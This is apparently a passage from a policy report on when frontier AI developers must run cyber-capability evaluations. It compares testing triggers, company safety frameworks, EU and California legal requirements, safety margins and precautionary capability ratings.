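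Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and so can schedule tests in advance. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute only as a first filter. Developers would then compare any model above the limit with a reference model to see whether the new one is materially more capable in ways that matter for cyber risk. This saves effort on minor models, but an improvement that uses little compute may never trigger the comparison.

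A fixed schedule ensures that tests happen even if nobody notices a change, but it works less well when progress is fast. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 between tests six months apart (2^(6/4.7)).

Testing more often can leave less time to do each test well, and rushed tests could miss more than better tests run less often. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) records that the company finished one round in 2024 three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Some of its earlier tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

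A jump in scores can trigger a deeper test only if someone has already run the benchmark on the new version. This trigger therefore depends on another rule, such as one that requires a quick automated test of every update.

Combining triggers closes many of the gaps, but changes outside the company are hard to cover because they don't coincide with any internal event that could trigger a test. If a researcher publishes better agent software, every model that can use it may become more capable that day. For this reason, OpenAI monitors new elicitation methods and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", without a deadline.

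### What the companies commit to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve company policies that existed in December 2025. Nine covered when or how often to test, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies of xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere did not. Companies typically planned to test during training and before and after deployment, but their commitments varied a lot in strength.

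The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before safeguards | Required before a covered release, on a version that almost never refuses. Required earlier if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk during development | Regular Risk Reports must include capability tests, but the policy sets no date for cyber tests |
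| After safeguards | Required once a model reaches a threshold | Risk Reports must discuss how well the safeguards work |
| Near deployment | Tests must reflect the release candidate, with no limit on how long before release they take place | No cyber test tied to each release |
| After release | New tests after significant changes in access, features or ability | A new Risk Report every three to six months |

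OpenAI's rule covers four main kinds of change:

- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent system that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features
- a minor update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be much more capable than expected

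The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The list is broad, and its second item covers cases that a rule based only on public release would not cover.

However, the rule applies only if the change could plausibly take a model to a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a Safeguards Report, which documents how well its protections work. Astra has already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber level. An update could therefore make Astra much better at hacking without taking it to a new level, and it's unclear whether the rule would require a full test for that alone.

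OpenAI had expected to deal with such problems earlier. It said in its 2025 framework that it would probably revise the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI still described the revision as future work.

Anthropic's policy centers on regular Risk Reports. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed by a cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model just after the cutoff and waited the full six months to publish its next report, almost seven months could pass before a Risk Report had to cover that model.

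Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed for certain risks. The policy lists chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research, but not cyberattacks. A model that improved mainly at hacking might therefore not trigger the early analysis.

By April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had no cyber entry in its table of capability thresholds. This is a change from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR listed as covering cyber operations. Anthropic still tests cyber capabilities and published detailed results for Claude Opus 5. It also handles some legal requirements in separate documents. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it to less on the timing of cyber tests than its practice might suggest.

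Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The company uses early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches such a level, as part of normal development. It can't do that reliably without also testing during development.

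Meta and Microsoft tie their assessments to decisions about development and release. In the policies METR compared, Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it can't reduce the risk. This commitment only works if Meta tests before the model is finished, as is also true of OpenAI's Critical level. Microsoft uses a "deeper capability assessment" to rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and then decides on safeguards and deployment. The test before safeguards is therefore central to the release decision, but the rating doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

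### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of rules. Its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in the *Preparedness Framework*. A cyber risk can therefore be too small for the *Preparedness Framework* but still fall under OpenAI's legal duties.

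A company that signs the EU Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a covered model on the EU market. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines itself. The Code suggests basing these points on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, development stage, or the model's users and tools. The lighter tests can be automated, so they resemble the early-warning tests some developers already run during training.

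OpenAI commits to reassessing a released model and updating its report if it has good reason to think the original case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, a new use or integration that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident. These cover several of the triggers in the first table.

At least every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if:

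- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code

The second exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but the old model may remain in use after a new one is released. If customers use the old model with better tools, its risk can rise while OpenAI is focused on the new one. A company that releases models often could also use the exception repeatedly.

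The first exception has a different weakness. New agent software can make an unchanged model more capable, so a developer has to retest with current tools before using this exception.

The Code also requires signatories, in a passage that METR quotes, to define risk tiers that include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". OpenAI's highest cyber tier, Tier 3, has the same definition as Critical. By that definition, Astra has reached that tier, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth to meet the requirement. The fourth tier would also give OpenAI a new threshold to test against, which its *Preparedness Framework* currently lacks.

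California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The law doesn't set a timetable for cyber tests, but it makes a company's own promises binding, so how often a company must test depends on what it has promised.

OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. In that document, OpenAI commits to automated tests before deployment but says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development and after release. Its lighter tests after a model update are also optional. The *Preparedness Framework* has more detailed triggers for testing, but OpenAI describes it as going beyond what the law requires in some cases.

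SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The developer decides what counts as a substantial modification and must explain in its framework how it decides. A new product built on an unchanged model, such as OpenAI's always-on agents, might not count, even if it gives the model more time and access.

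California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement makes it harder for a company to withhold a worrying result, but it doesn't specify which tests the company must run. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

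### Leaving a safety margin

A developer can avoid some retesting by acting before a model reaches a threshold. Suppose it judges that a score of 60% on some test would mark a dangerous level of ability. It could strengthen its safeguards at 43%, and then allow some further training before the next full test. The margin has to cover both the expected improvement and the error in the measurement:

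margin = monthly gain × months until the next result + measurement error

If scores rise by 4 points a month and the test could be off by 5 points, a developer whose next result is three months away needs a margin of 17 points (4 × 3 + 5). The margin rises to 29 points if the next result is six months away.

The main argument for a margin is that it gives the developer time to prepare safeguards and tighten security before the model becomes dangerous. A margin also means that small updates don't each require a new decision, and it allows for tests that fall somewhat short of eliciting the model's full capabilities.

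The argument against it is that the developer has to predict how fast the model will improve. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% to 76% in late 2025, or roughly 16 points a month. Growth at that rate would use up the 12 points allowed for it in the example in about three weeks. The scores probably overstated the gain in ability, but a developer that saw only the scores could not have known that at the time.

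Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in scale before a model reached a dangerous level. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

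How long a sixfold buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal pace, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. The buffer would then last about ten months, which is long enough if tests are run every six months. If progress were twice as fast, effective scale would grow 81-fold in a year in Anthropic's example, and the buffer would run out after about five months, before the next scheduled test.

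Even a correct forecast of scale wouldn't cover improvements that need little computing power. A margin works best between planned tests of the same model with the same tools. If the developer changes the tools, it should measure again, because the change may already have used up much of the margin.

### Assuming that a model has crossed the threshold

A developer can also prepare as if a model had already crossed a threshold, rather than try to determine exactly when it does. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High level of cyber capability. It was preparing safeguards for that level, though it did not formally rate every new model High.

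In some cases, OpenAI has gone further and classified models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out. With Astra, this led OpenAI to add monitoring and security measures 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating.

This approach makes sense when missing a dangerous model would cost much more than protecting a harmless one unnecessarily. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the cost of failing to protect it if it has, and c the cost of protecting it if it hasn't. Precaution is worthwhile when

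p × L > (1 − p) × c

If missing a threshold would do ten times as much harm as applying unnecessary safeguards, then applying safeguards does less expected harm once p, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, exceeds about 9% (1/11). A developer can't measure these harms precisely, but the calculation shows why it may reasonably apply safeguards to a model that probably doesn't need them.

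OpenAI's ratings since December 2025 also support its assumption about High. It rated all three GPT-5.6 models High and later rated Astra Critical, so preparing for High was not excessive for those models.

Strict safeguards on a weak model mostly burden legitimate users, blocking some of their work while adding little protection. If every model has the same strict safeguards, customers also can't choose a less restricted one for harmless work that only looks dangerous.

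A precautionary rating can also hide poor measurement. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability but can't prove that a model has reached it. As models approach the maximum score on those tests, developers can no longer use them to rule out that level. A precautionary rating may then reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's ability, and a company that has already applied its safeguards has less reason to build better tests.

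Assuming that a model has High capability also doesn't show whether its safeguards work. If anything, it makes testing with safeguards more important, because the developer no longer relies on the model being too weak to cause harm. OpenAI accordingly announced plans in December for outside experts to try to get past its combined defenses. A developer that assumes every model is High still has to find out whether one has reached Critical.

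Extending the assumption to Critical would be much more burdensome, because those safeguards apply during development too. When OpenAI imposed its strictest security requirements on Astra and all cyber-related work in August, many tasks had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems. Doing the same for every small experimental model would slow a lot of research that poses little danger. It would be easier to quickly compare each of those models with an older one that OpenAI has thoroughly tested and found to be below Critical, and apply the strictest rules only if the comparison can't show that the new model is weaker.
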